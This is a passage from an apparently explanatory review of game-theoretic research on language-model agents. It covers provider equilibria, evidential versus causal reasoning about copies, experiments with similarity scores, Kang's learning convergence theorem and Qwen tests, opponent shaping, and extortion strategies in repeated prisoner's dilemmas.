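| Defect in both roles | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The larger provider does best by telling all its clients to cooperate, even though a tenth of their opponents defect. The smaller provider's clients therefore face cooperators 90% of the time, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 by defecting, compared with −2 by cooperating. This pair of instructions is the only equilibrium. Both providers act in their clients' interests, and neither needs a theory of how copies should reason about each other, because each provider causes the moves of all its clients.

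The paper proves that in any prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in this form, a provider with a large enough share does worse than its small rival. In other games, a large share can help. For example, in a three-role game that rewards the majority action, the provider with more clients always does better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger provider's clients would have a good reason to leave, but the model keeps each provider's share fixed. With these payoffs, once a provider's share falls below half, telling all its clients to cooperate is no longer its best reply to a rival that defects.

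Clients of the same provider can also get very different payoffs, which the provider's total doesn't show. If each provider advises half the clients, one equilibrium is for both to tell row clients to cooperate and column clients to defect. Each provider then averages −2.5 per client, and would average −2.75 if it told all its clients to cooperate or −3 if it told them all to defect. But every row client gets −5, while every column client gets 0. A row client who defected instead would get −4, so this equilibrium depends heavily on the assumption that clients obey.

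### A folk theorem for providers

When providers meet repeatedly, they can sustain many more outcomes, as in the standard folk theorem. The target can be any combination of average payoffs that the providers can jointly produce and that gives each more than its minmax payoff. For any ε > 0 and γ > 0, *Who Is Really Playing?* constructs strategies that form an ε-equilibrium for every sufficiently high δ and give each provider a payoff within γ of its target.

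In the 90/10 example, cooperation by everyone gives both providers −2. The larger provider can guarantee itself −2.3 and the smaller one −4, so the theorem covers this outcome. To sustain it, the larger provider threatens to hold the smaller one to −4. But the larger provider can't tell which opponents the smaller one advises, so it would have to make its own clients defect on everyone, which mostly means on each other. Its own average would fall to −4 while the punishment lasted, whereas universal cooperation gives it only 0.3 more than the −2.3 it can guarantee itself. The theorem shows that the strategies are approximately a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the larger provider would want to carry out the punishment.

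After each round, providers see how often clients in each role chose each action, but not who advised whom. With three or more providers, this makes blame hard to assign. In the paper's example, suspects in a heist accuse one another, and each provider advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the other two. If 1% too many burglars accuse the planner, any of the three providers could be responsible.

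The proof solves this by reviewing one provider at a time. The provider under review gives all its clients in each role the same test instruction at random times that only it knows in advance. The other providers know its share, so they know the largest shift in behaviour it could cause alone. If another provider keeps deviating, it will eventually do so during a test. The combined shift will then be larger than one provider could cause, which clears the provider under review, and the review moves to the next provider. If unusual frequencies appear more often than the tests should produce them, the others punish the provider under review for a fixed number of rounds.

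The result is only an ε-equilibrium because the construction keeps the gains from deviating below ε but can't remove them. A provider under review can replace some of its tests with profitable deviations and stay within the permitted number. Another provider can deviate for a while before a test exposes it.

The theorem also assumes that providers try to maximise what their clients earn as a group. Companies today mostly train models to be useful to each user separately, and the paper presents its analysis as a possible future. Until providers behave this way, it remains natural to treat the agents themselves as the players and ask how an agent should reason about a copy of itself.

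### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree about how an agent should play against another agent that runs on the same model. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent has chosen it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes and holds fixed anything the action can't influence.

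Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the usual payoffs, an evidential reasoner values cooperating at 3m and defecting at m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better when m exceeds 5/7, about 71%. A causal reasoner instead uses one probability q that the other player cooperates, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better.

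In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a formal theory of agents that reason evidentially. Standard theory describes what they call a decoupled agent, which has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate from it. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, which they define as joint descriptions of the agent's own behaviour and everything around it, including other agents. The agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, and learns from both.

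A small invented example shows the difference. Before choosing, an agent considers three possible universes.

| Universe | Prior probability | Agent cooperates | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run a policy that cooperates here | 0.3 | Always | Always |
| Both run a policy that defects here | 0.3 | Never | Never |
| Their policies are unrelated | 0.4 | Half the time | Half the time, independently |

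If the agent cooperates, the second universe is impossible. The probability that the other player cooperates is then (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.8, and cooperating is worth 2.4. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.8, so the embedded agent cooperates. A decoupled agent with the same overall beliefs gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whichever action it takes. It values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3, so it defects.

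With unrelated policies that cooperate half the time, and the two shared policies equally likely, cooperation is better once the total probability of a shared policy exceeds 3/7. An agent could become that confident by observing past behaviour. If it starts with a probability of 20%, and learns that both players made the same choice in an earlier situation where unrelated agents would agree half the time, the odds of a shared policy double. After two such matches the probability is 50%, which is enough. A match is very weak evidence of a shared policy when unrelated agents would almost always agree anyway. If they would agree 95% of the time, for example because nearly everyone retaliates against a persistent defector, the agent needs 22 matches.

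The calculation requires the agent to be unsure of its own choice. If the agent were certain that it would cooperate, the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects would be undefined.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of other agents. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the actual similarities between agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among those they consider possible.

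The subjective version is much weaker. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what its partner would have done if the agent had defected. It may go on believing that its partner would have defected too, even if the partner cooperates unconditionally.

### The causal objection

The obvious objection is that the agent's choice correlates with its copy's choice but doesn't influence it. Defection earns more whichever choice the copy makes, so an agent that cooperates because this is evidence that the copy will cooperate gives up a point or two without changing what the copy does.

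Evidential theorists reply that agents who accept this argument can expect their copies to accept it too, so they earn 1 each, while copies who reject it earn 3 each. Causal theorists answer that the second pair earns more only because each member has a more favourable opponent, since either could have earned 5 by choosing differently. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the rational one for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) use similarity-based reasoning to describe how models behave, but doubt that they can settle whether an ideal agent should reason that way.

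The two theories disagree about agents that are uncertain what policy they share. If the agents know the policy and the program samples each reply separately, one agent's move carries no further information about the other's, and both theories recommend defection. If both agents are deterministic and receive identical prompts, it is hard to imagine one answering differently while the other stays the same, because the same computation produces both answers.

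The causal objection applies to the users whatever their agents believe. Suppose two agents cooperate because each is told in its prompt that the other agent is very similar. If one user adds "always defect" to their prompt and the other prompt stays the same, the first user's payoff rises from 3 to 5. Cooperation that depends on a fixed statement of similarity is therefore not an equilibrium of the prompt game.

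Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game is restated so that players submit policies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that respond to a measure of how different the two players' policies are. Suppose both players submit a rule that cooperates only if the measured difference is small. If one player submits a defecting policy instead, the measured difference rises, the opponent's rule defects as well, and the player who deviated earns 1 instead of 3. The change of policy causes the opponent's defection, so a causal reasoner can accept this equilibrium too.

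### Equilibrium with partial similarity

Agents are seldom exact copies, since even two with the same model usually have different prompts. Kundu and colleagues therefore introduce a number b, the probability that the other player would change strategy in the same way. Two players with the same strategy s are in a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

U(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) U(s′, s) + b U(s′, s′).

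At b = 0 this is the Nash condition, and at b = 1 it requires only that no other strategy earns more against itself than s does. The right-hand side is also what a provider with market share b earns per client if it instructs its agents to play s′ in both roles while everyone else follows s. For the provider, b is the share of opponents whose moves it controls, whereas for an agent reasoning about copies it is only a belief.

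In the game that Kundu and colleagues use, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. A player who switches to cooperation from mutual defection gets 2b instead of 1, and one who switches to defection from mutual cooperation gets 3 − 2b instead of 2. The first switch raises the player's payoff only when b is above 1/2, and the second only when b is below 1/2, so defection is the equilibrium below that value and cooperation above it. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, in the same order, mutual defection is an equilibrium up to b = 1/4 and mutual cooperation from b = 2/3. Between those values, the equilibrium strategy cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b).

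The same condition applies to whole strategies in a repeated game. Two Forgivers at δ = 0.9 must be deterred from switching to permanent defection, which earns 3.105. If the opponent would make the same switch with probability b, the expected payoff from switching is 3.105(1 − b) + b. Once b reaches 5%, this is no more than the 3 each player earns from mutual cooperation.

A deviation that adapts after the first round is harder to deter than permanent defection. It defects in the first round, then defects permanently if the other player cooperated and cooperates permanently if both defected. This strategy exploits Forgiver as effectively as permanent defection does, but earns 2.8 against itself. Deterring it requires b of about 34%. An analyst who tests only permanent defection would greatly overestimate how stable the two Forgivers are.

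### What models do when told that they are similar

Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. The prompt added that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points. The models played a single round, and each gave a probability for each action. Each model answered ten times for each value of X.

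| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Cooperation rises over several steps to 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Cooperation jumps sharply to 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Cooperation rises to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperation peaks at 70% when the score is 80, then returns to 0 |
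| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Randomises | Cooperation rises slowly |

The six models in the first three rows all began to cooperate fully at a score between 60% and 80%. The formula gives a threshold of 50%, but it relies on only one interpretation of the score. In some models' reasoning, the other agent copies them with probability X and otherwise defects, which also gives 50%. In a few models' reasoning, it otherwise does the opposite of what they do, which raises the threshold to 75%.

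The written reasoning suggests that the models cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons, and it found that maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini gave the causal argument for defecting even at 100% similarity. Claude did too, reasoning that two identical agents would both see that defection is dominant. That prediction was correct, but an agent that knows its copy will make the same choice still has to decide which choice to make.

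Other changes test the formula better. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10% to 30%. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched abruptly near 50%, as the formula predicts. The formula fails in a three-player public goods game, where the threshold is again 50% but only Gemini cooperated at high rates. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models were deterred because, at 50% similarity, both other players contribute only a quarter of the time. But each contribution adds the same amount regardless of how many others there are, so a player maximising points should consider only the expected number of contributions.

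The wording also affected whether the models cooperated. When the same scores were expressed as a percentage "different" or "dissimilar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

The most serious problem is that most models hardly considered where a score came from. Kundu and colleagues attributed the scores to ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement between random sequences was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when a score based on those sequences reached 100%. A platform could therefore induce cooperation between agents that have nothing in common.

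Kundu and colleagues also had the models play with scores calculated from their real answers. Average payoffs were 1.73 with scores from moral dilemmas and 1.02 with scores from a very hard academic exam, where 1 would mean everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated. Since the models respond to a given score in much the same way whatever its source, this difference probably reflects how often their answers agreed. A model like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, would exploit any player that cooperated because the score was high.

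Some researchers tell the model who its opponent is instead of giving it a score. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a repeated public goods game, and in one condition the researchers told them in the prompt that they were playing against themselves. Kundu and colleagues report that this changed how much the models contributed. They also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether both were the same model.

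### Reconciling cooperation with single-round defection

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. The paper attributes this to similarity inference, in which an agent that judges its partner to be similar treats its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Several differences in study design could explain why the results differ.

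One difference is what the agents know about each other. Kundu and colleagues report that the agents in the 2026 experiments see either the complete history of their direct interactions or how both of them played against the same programmed opponents. A standard single-round prompt includes neither. This information can matter a great deal. In Kundu and colleagues' own results, six models that defected without a similarity score cooperated fully in the same game when given a high score.

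The way an agent chooses may also matter. A planner might use a model to predict what will follow each possible action, then pick the action with the best predicted result. These predictions are conditional on the planner's own move, so they include any correlation the model has learned between that move and those of other agents. The planner therefore acts on evidential reasoning even if nobody instructed it to. A model that answers a prompt directly can instead repeat the textbook argument that defection is dominant, as GPT-5.4 mini did. Its defection would then be weak evidence of how the same model would act inside a planner.

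If agents have met before and expect to meet again, some of their cooperation could come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from inferring that they are alike. Having each agent play the same programmed opponents avoids this problem, because it shows the agents how alike they are without giving them any past dealings with each other to reward or punish.

A record of matching moves doesn't always lead to cooperation. In the ten-round matches described earlier, two copies of GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds, then both defected in the last. But those nine rounds were weak evidence of a shared policy, since most other partners would have cooperated too.

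Similar models may also cooperate without reasoning about their similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of models playing eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, even after accounting for differences in performance. Shared cooperative tendencies would produce this pattern.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show two agents records of how each had treated the same third parties, then have them play one final round. Some records would be real, and others would be altered to make the agents look different from each other. If the agents cooperated less after seeing altered records, they would be responding to evidence of similarity. Running the test both with agents that use a planner and with agents that answer directly would show how much of the cooperation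 comes from the planning method.

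## Predicting whether agents learn their way to equilibrium

An equilibrium test shows whether a player could do better against a given opponent, but not how two agents that initially know nothing about each other would come to play an equilibrium. They might learn to if each watches the other, forms expectations about its future moves and responds well to them. A language model can learn this way without any change to its weights, because the record of play in its prompt grows each round. Economists worked out when such learning leads to a Nash equilibrium and when it can't, and Kang applies their results to language model agents.

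An agent that learns in this way still has one fixed strategy in the formal sense. Kang points out that its initial beliefs, its rule for updating them and its rule for choosing actions are all fixed before the first round. Together they determine the probability of each action after every possible history, however much the agent's behaviour changes during a match.

### The grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the main positive result in 1993. In their model, each player starts by assigning probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays a best response to the resulting forecast. The result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that no player may give probability zero to a course of play that the actual strategies can produce. The simplest way to meet this condition is to give the opponent's true strategy any positive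 probability. Each player's forecasts then become accurate, and because everyone plays a best response to them, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an agent's opponent plays tit-for-tat, but the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance of that and a 99% chance that the opponent flips a fair coin every round. Each move that tit-for-tat predicts correctly doubles the odds in its favour. The agent's belief in tit-for-tat reaches 56% after seven moves and 99.4% after fourteen. If that belief had started at zero, no evidence would have raised it.

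An agent can predict its opponent's moves correctly without identifying the opponent's strategy. If both players always cooperate, an agent that can't tell whether its opponent is playing GRIM or tit-for-tat will still predict every move correctly.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee. A player's beliefs must allow for the opponent's true strategy, but the opponent is also learning and optimising, so that strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs. According to Kang's summary, requiring players both to keep a grain of truth and to respond perfectly after every possible history can lead to a contradiction.

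Matching pennies illustrates the conflict, though this isn't Nachbar's proof. One player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If neither player randomises, and each correctly predicts the other's next move and responds optimally, their choices must both match and differ, which is impossible.

Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that the contradiction disappears in many games if players only have to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes. They can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. The contradiction remains in a class that Norman calls MM\* games. A game is MM\* if every player's minmax payoff is higher than the most that player can secure by committing to a single action, when the opponent gives its best response to that action.

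In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to defection gets 1, which equals the minmax payoff, so the game is not MM\*. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, either player who commits to heads or tails gets −1, which is below the minmax payoff of 0, so learning can still fail there.

### Responding to one sampled hypothesis

The classical results assume that players weigh every hypothesis about their opponents by its probability and choose the best overall response. Kang considers this a poor description of language models, whose choices often don't follow from the probabilities they state. Kang's agents use a simpler rule called posterior-sampling best response. Each agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current (posterior) probabilities, then plays a best response as if that hypothesis were true.

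The cost of this shortcut has a simple upper limit. Put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the agent's posterior probabilities. As far as the agent can tell, the true strategy and the sampled one are two independent draws from the same distribution. They are the same with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, and in that case the agent's plan is the best one available. If they differ, the agent loses at most 1. Compared with the best plan given its beliefs, the expected loss is therefore at most

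1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The limit is 0.5 when the beliefs are evenly split and zero when the agent is certain.

The actual loss can be far smaller. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to its opponent playing GRIM and 0.1 to its opponent always cooperating, with δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs. The best plan is to cooperate throughout, which earns 3 against either opponent. If the agent samples the "always cooperate" hypothesis, it defects throughout, which earns 1.4 against GRIM and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. Given its beliefs, that averages 1.76. The agent samples this hypothesis a tenth of the time, so its expected loss is 0.124 points, or about 0.025 on the 0 to 1 scale.

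This holds only if the agent samples a plan once and keeps to it. An agent that resamples every round has a 10% chance each time of choosing to defect. As long as both players cooperate, its beliefs can't improve, because both hypotheses predict cooperation. Its first defection comes in round ten on average, and the expected loss rises to 0.65 points. With beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01, it loses about 0.14 points, more than the 0.10 that the formula allows for a fixed plan.

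Some uncertainty about an opponent's strategy doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. Once someone has defected against it, a GRIM player behaves like one that always defects, so an agent that assigns 50% to each strategy makes the right plan whichever it samples. Kang therefore treats two opponent strategies as equivalent after a given history if every plan the agent could follow has the same payoff against both. The loss is then at most twice the probability the agent assigns to strategies not equivalent to the true one.

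### What the convergence theorem assumes

Kang's main theorem is about the continuation game, meaning the rest of the game after some round. Take any ε above 0. With probability 1, there is a round after which the players' future play always stays within ε of the play that some ε-equilibrium of the continuation game would produce. For agents that use posterior sampling, the theorem needs all of these assumptions:

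- The game has finitely many players and actions and never ends. Each player has a discount factor below 1, which can be private.
- Everyone sees all actions and knows the payoffs.
- Given the history, the players randomise independently.
- The stage game is not MM\*.
- Each player considers a finite menu of opponent strategies, and gives positive probability to the one the opponent really follows.
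- Along the path of play, each player's beliefs converge on the opponent's true strategy or on strategies equivalent to it.
- Every player updates by Bayes' rule and uses posterior sampling after every history.
- Every player carries out the plan it selects.

The last step of the proof shows why the theorem describes the agents' play and not their strategies. Suppose two agents cooperate because each mistakenly believes the other would punish a defection forever. Neither ever defects, so neither discovers the mistake. The proof constructs new strategies that would carry out the expected punishment, and these form an equilibrium with the same path of play. The agents' own strategies may not form an equilibrium, much as in the subjective embedded equilibrium described earlier.

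The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes. The agent in the tit-for-tat example needed fourteen rounds to become 99% sure. If the chance of another round is δ = 0.9, only 23% of matches last longer than that. Most matches would end while the agents were still learning, and with discounting, those early rounds get most of the weight in the payoffs.

The equilibrium that agents reach may also be a poor one. The agent that resamples between GRIM and always cooperate will eventually defect, discover that it is facing GRIM, and defect from then on. Play has then converged to an equilibrium of the continuation game, but the payoff is 1 per round instead of 3.

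Kang extends the theorem to agents that don't know their payoffs and see only their own noisy rewards. Each agent also samples a table of its own payoffs from a finite set that includes the true one. It must know what kind of noise affects the rewards, and its beliefs about payoffs must become accurate enough to identify the right plan.

### Agents that predict only the next move

An agent that looks one round ahead needs to know less about its opponent, but the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Kang proves this weaker guarantee for two kinds of agent.

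The first samples a hypothesis about the opponent and plays a best response to what that hypothesis predicts for the current round. If every player does this, and their beliefs settle on hypotheses that are right about the current round's incentives, play in each round eventually becomes an ε-equilibrium of the stage game.

The second is the predict-then-act agent, modelled on the prompts that helped GPT-4 alternate in the battle of the sexes. It predicts the opponent's single most likely move and responds to it. If all players do this without randomising, and all learn to predict the path of play, then from some round on their actions form an exact Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round.

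In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that look only one round ahead reach mutual defection, the equilibrium of the single-round game, without any learning, because defection is dominant. Looking one round ahead is also enough for the battle of the sexes, where matching the other player is the best response, but it can't support cooperation that depends on the threat of future punishment.

### Qwen in five repeated games

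Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, using three decision rules:

- **Direct choice:** the model names its action, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- **Predict-then-act:** the model predicts the other player's move, then a second prompt asks for its best action given that prediction.
- **Posterior sampling:** the model names one strategy from a menu as its guess about the opponent. A program then simulates the rest of the game for each strategy the agent could use, and plays the next move of the one that scores best.

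In every match, two copies of the model used the same rule. A match lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after that. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, and three with a commercial or social story. In the promotion game, two brands do best by taking turns cutting prices. In the Samaritan game, a helper wants the recipient to work. In the lemons game, a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

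The first experiment measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either an equilibrium of the stage game or the path of a chosen cooperative equilibrium. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except direct choice, which scored 0% in the lemons game. This test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes, so two players choosing by coin flip would score 50%.

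In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative strategy and told the model to "strongly expect" it from the other player. Only play that followed this cooperative path counted toward the score. Direct choice and predict-then-act scored 0% in all five games. Posterior sampling scored 100% in three games and 99.5% (one missed round out of 220) in the other two.

The third experiment repeated both measurements without telling the agents their payoffs. They had to learn from noisy rewards.

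| Game | Any equilibrium: direct | Any equilibrium: predict first | Any equilibrium: sampling | Cooperative path: direct | Cooperative path: predict first | Cooperative path: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
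| Samaritan | 69.1% | 60.0% | 90.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Kang concludes that agents need to plan more than one round ahead to sustain cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma results fit this, but the predict-then-act prompt has the model choose the best option "in this round", which is practically an instruction to ignore the future.

The battle of the sexes doesn't fit the explanation. Kang calculates that its cooperative path needs no patience, since each prescribed move is already the best response in a single round. A predict-then-act agent that expected the prescribed moves should have followed the path perfectly. The 0% score must have another cause, such as the players settling on a different way to coordinate.

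### How far the theorem applies to a plainly prompted model

In the posterior-sampling condition, the language model outputs only the name of a strategy, and ordinary code does the simulating and optimising needed to select the action. In the cooperative experiments, the prompt also told the model which strategy to expect. When payoffs were noisy, code also learned the payoffs, using a set of candidate payoff tables centred on the true one. The gap between 0% and nearly 100% therefore mostly measures what the planning program adds. Testing the model's own ability would require switching its reasoning on, giving it the same information and letting it choose the action.

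It is also doubtful whether the posterior-sampling agents meet the theorem's assumptions. Kang checks the assumptions about beliefs for menus of eight strategies per player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the menu contains GRIM, always defect and six repeating patterns. It omits always cooperate because an agent could not distinguish it from GRIM while both sides cooperated. The check also assumes that the opponent is playing GRIM, in which case any wrong hypothesis fails within four rounds.

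But the opponent in the experiments was another posterior-sampling agent. Its strategy depends on its own changing beliefs and random draws, so it may not match anything on the menu. Choosing a tidy menu therefore doesn't remove Nachbar's difficulty. The program that ran the experiments could also use a broader menu than the one Kang checked, and its cooperative strategy for the prisoner's dilemma punished for three rounds instead of forever. The program sampled a new hypothesis every round, whereas in the theorem each agent carries out the plan it selected.

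None of this makes the theorem wrong. The agents cooperated, and they may well have been close to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

A plainly prompted model is even further from meeting the assumptions. Kang argues that such models nearly satisfy them without special training, and cites research in which learning from examples in a prompt resembles Bayesian updating. That research mainly covers settings where the thing to be learned stays the same, and it is evidence only about the model's forecasts. The theorem also assumes that the model acts well on its forecasts. GPT-4 could predict an alternating opponent's moves and still fail to alternate itself, and the studies that led Kang to drop the assumption of exact best responses found a similar mismatch between beliefs and choices. Even if a model samples its actions, it may not be sampling a hypothesis about its opponent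 and optimising against it, as the theorem assumes.

Both requirements are measurable. An analyst could ask a model for the probability of each possible next move, compare those forecasts with what the opponent does, and check whether the forecasts improve during the match. The analyst would then compute how much more the agent could have earned by responding optimally to its own forecasts. Next-move forecasts are enough for the weaker theorem, but the stronger one requires forecasts of how the opponent would respond to different plans, which are much harder to elicit.

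A short history window can also stop learning before it is complete. In the tit-for-tat example, an agent that sees only the last ten moves can raise the odds of the true strategy by at most a factor of 2¹⁰. Its belief in that strategy stays below 92% however long the match lasts, so the limit on its loss never falls below about 0.16. Kang's framework allows strategies with limited memory, but an agent's beliefs can keep becoming more certain only if its evidence keeps accumulating.

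The theorem therefore serves best as a specification for building an agent. If a developer adds a planner and a good menu of strategies to a model, and the opponents' strategies are on that menu, the theorem gives some reason to expect stable play. It gives much less reason to expect stable play from two chatbots that receive only the rules and the record of play.

### When training changes the model

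A prompted policy is defined for one fixed model M. If a developer trains the model on the results of its matches, each update produces a new M and therefore a new policy, even if the prompt and the visible history stay the same.

Retraining a model between matches also changes the best reply to it. Suppose a model starts out cooperating unconditionally, and its developer retrains it after every match of 20 rounds. If the opponent exploited it, the new version always defects. An opponent that plays the best reply to each version earns 5 per round in the first match and 1 per round afterwards, an average of 1.8 over five matches. An opponent that cooperates throughout earns 3 per round. Defecting earns more against the first version alone, but it leads the developer to replace that version with one that always defects.

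If we treat the whole training run as a single long game, the agent again has a fixed strategy, made up of its initial weights and training procedure. The history then includes every match used for training. This description is valid, but prompting the current version of the model reveals very little of that strategy. An equilibrium test would also have to consider new kinds of deviation, such as changing how often the model trains.

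### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, a player chooses its moves partly for their effect on the other player's next learning update. The shaper may accept lower payoffs now to get a more favourable opponent later. LOLA, a method from 2018, calculated this effect from the opponent's learning rule, which the shaper had to know. In later methods, the shaper learns the effect by trial and error, so it doesn't need to know the rule. ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapts these later methods to language models.

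Garcia Segura and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. An ordinary learner updates its weights after every match of 20 rounds and treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The shaper updates only after every five matches and tries to maximize its total reward over all 100 rounds. The count of outcomes in its prompt, described earlier, covers all the matches so far, which gives it indirect evidence of how the opponent is changing.

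In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first. It then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
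| Chicken (each wants the other to give way) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (joint hunting pays most) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a shaper that prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores imply that the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was about 4 in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper scored close to the maximum.

Only the result in chicken fits Garcia Segura and colleagues' description of the shaper as guiding opponents towards "exploitable equilibria". The outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies can't be Nash equilibria, because the opponent could have earned more with a different strategy. It earned 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, where always defecting would have guaranteed it 1, and −0.99 in matching pennies, where flipping a coin would have earned 0 on average. Two ordinary learners reached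 an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and adding a shaper moved play away from it.

It is odd that a learner would keep cooperating for almost no reward. The reason may be that this kind of training uses only the actions the model takes, so if the model almost always cooperates, its training rarely includes the reward for defecting.

Shaping can help or harm the opponent, depending on the shaper's objective. In the last two rows of the table, it helps. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both choosing the safe but poor option, while the shaper led its opponent to the better equilibrium. In the last game, the opponent learned to cooperate even though it had ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

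Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the labels of the actions to obtain opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. After training, the shaper earned at least 3.95 against all of them, so the effect didn't depend on an especially gullible opponent. Extra information didn't explain the effect either, since an ordinary learner that received a summary of the current match didn't gain the same power.

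The experiments used one small model, games with two actions, and single-token replies. They show that a language model can be vulnerable to shaping by an opponent while it trains on its own interactions. A deployed model with fixed weights can't be shaped this way, although an opponent may still be able to influence how it learns in context.

### Training against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) base a proposal on that second kind of influence in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small sequence models, which predict or choose the next item from everything that came before. These models learn from context in a similar way to language models, though they are not language models themselves. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma in matches of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen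 memory-one strategy. The agent received no label for its opponent's type, so it had to infer the type from the opponent's moves.

Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement learning method and with a new one in which the agent uses its own sequence model to simulate what would follow each action. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if they trained on the mixture but were told whom they faced.

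Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate player makes cooperation the opponent's best response while keeping most of the gains for itself. With the payoffs used in this reference, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. In a very long match, an opponent that always defects gets 1 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 1.91. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating, but the extortioner then gets 3.73.

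They tested the explanation in three steps. First, they trained agents only against random memory-one strategies, and these agents learned to identify their opponent and find a good response within a single match. They then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent will give in to extortion. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other, and both became more cooperative, within matches and from one match to the next.

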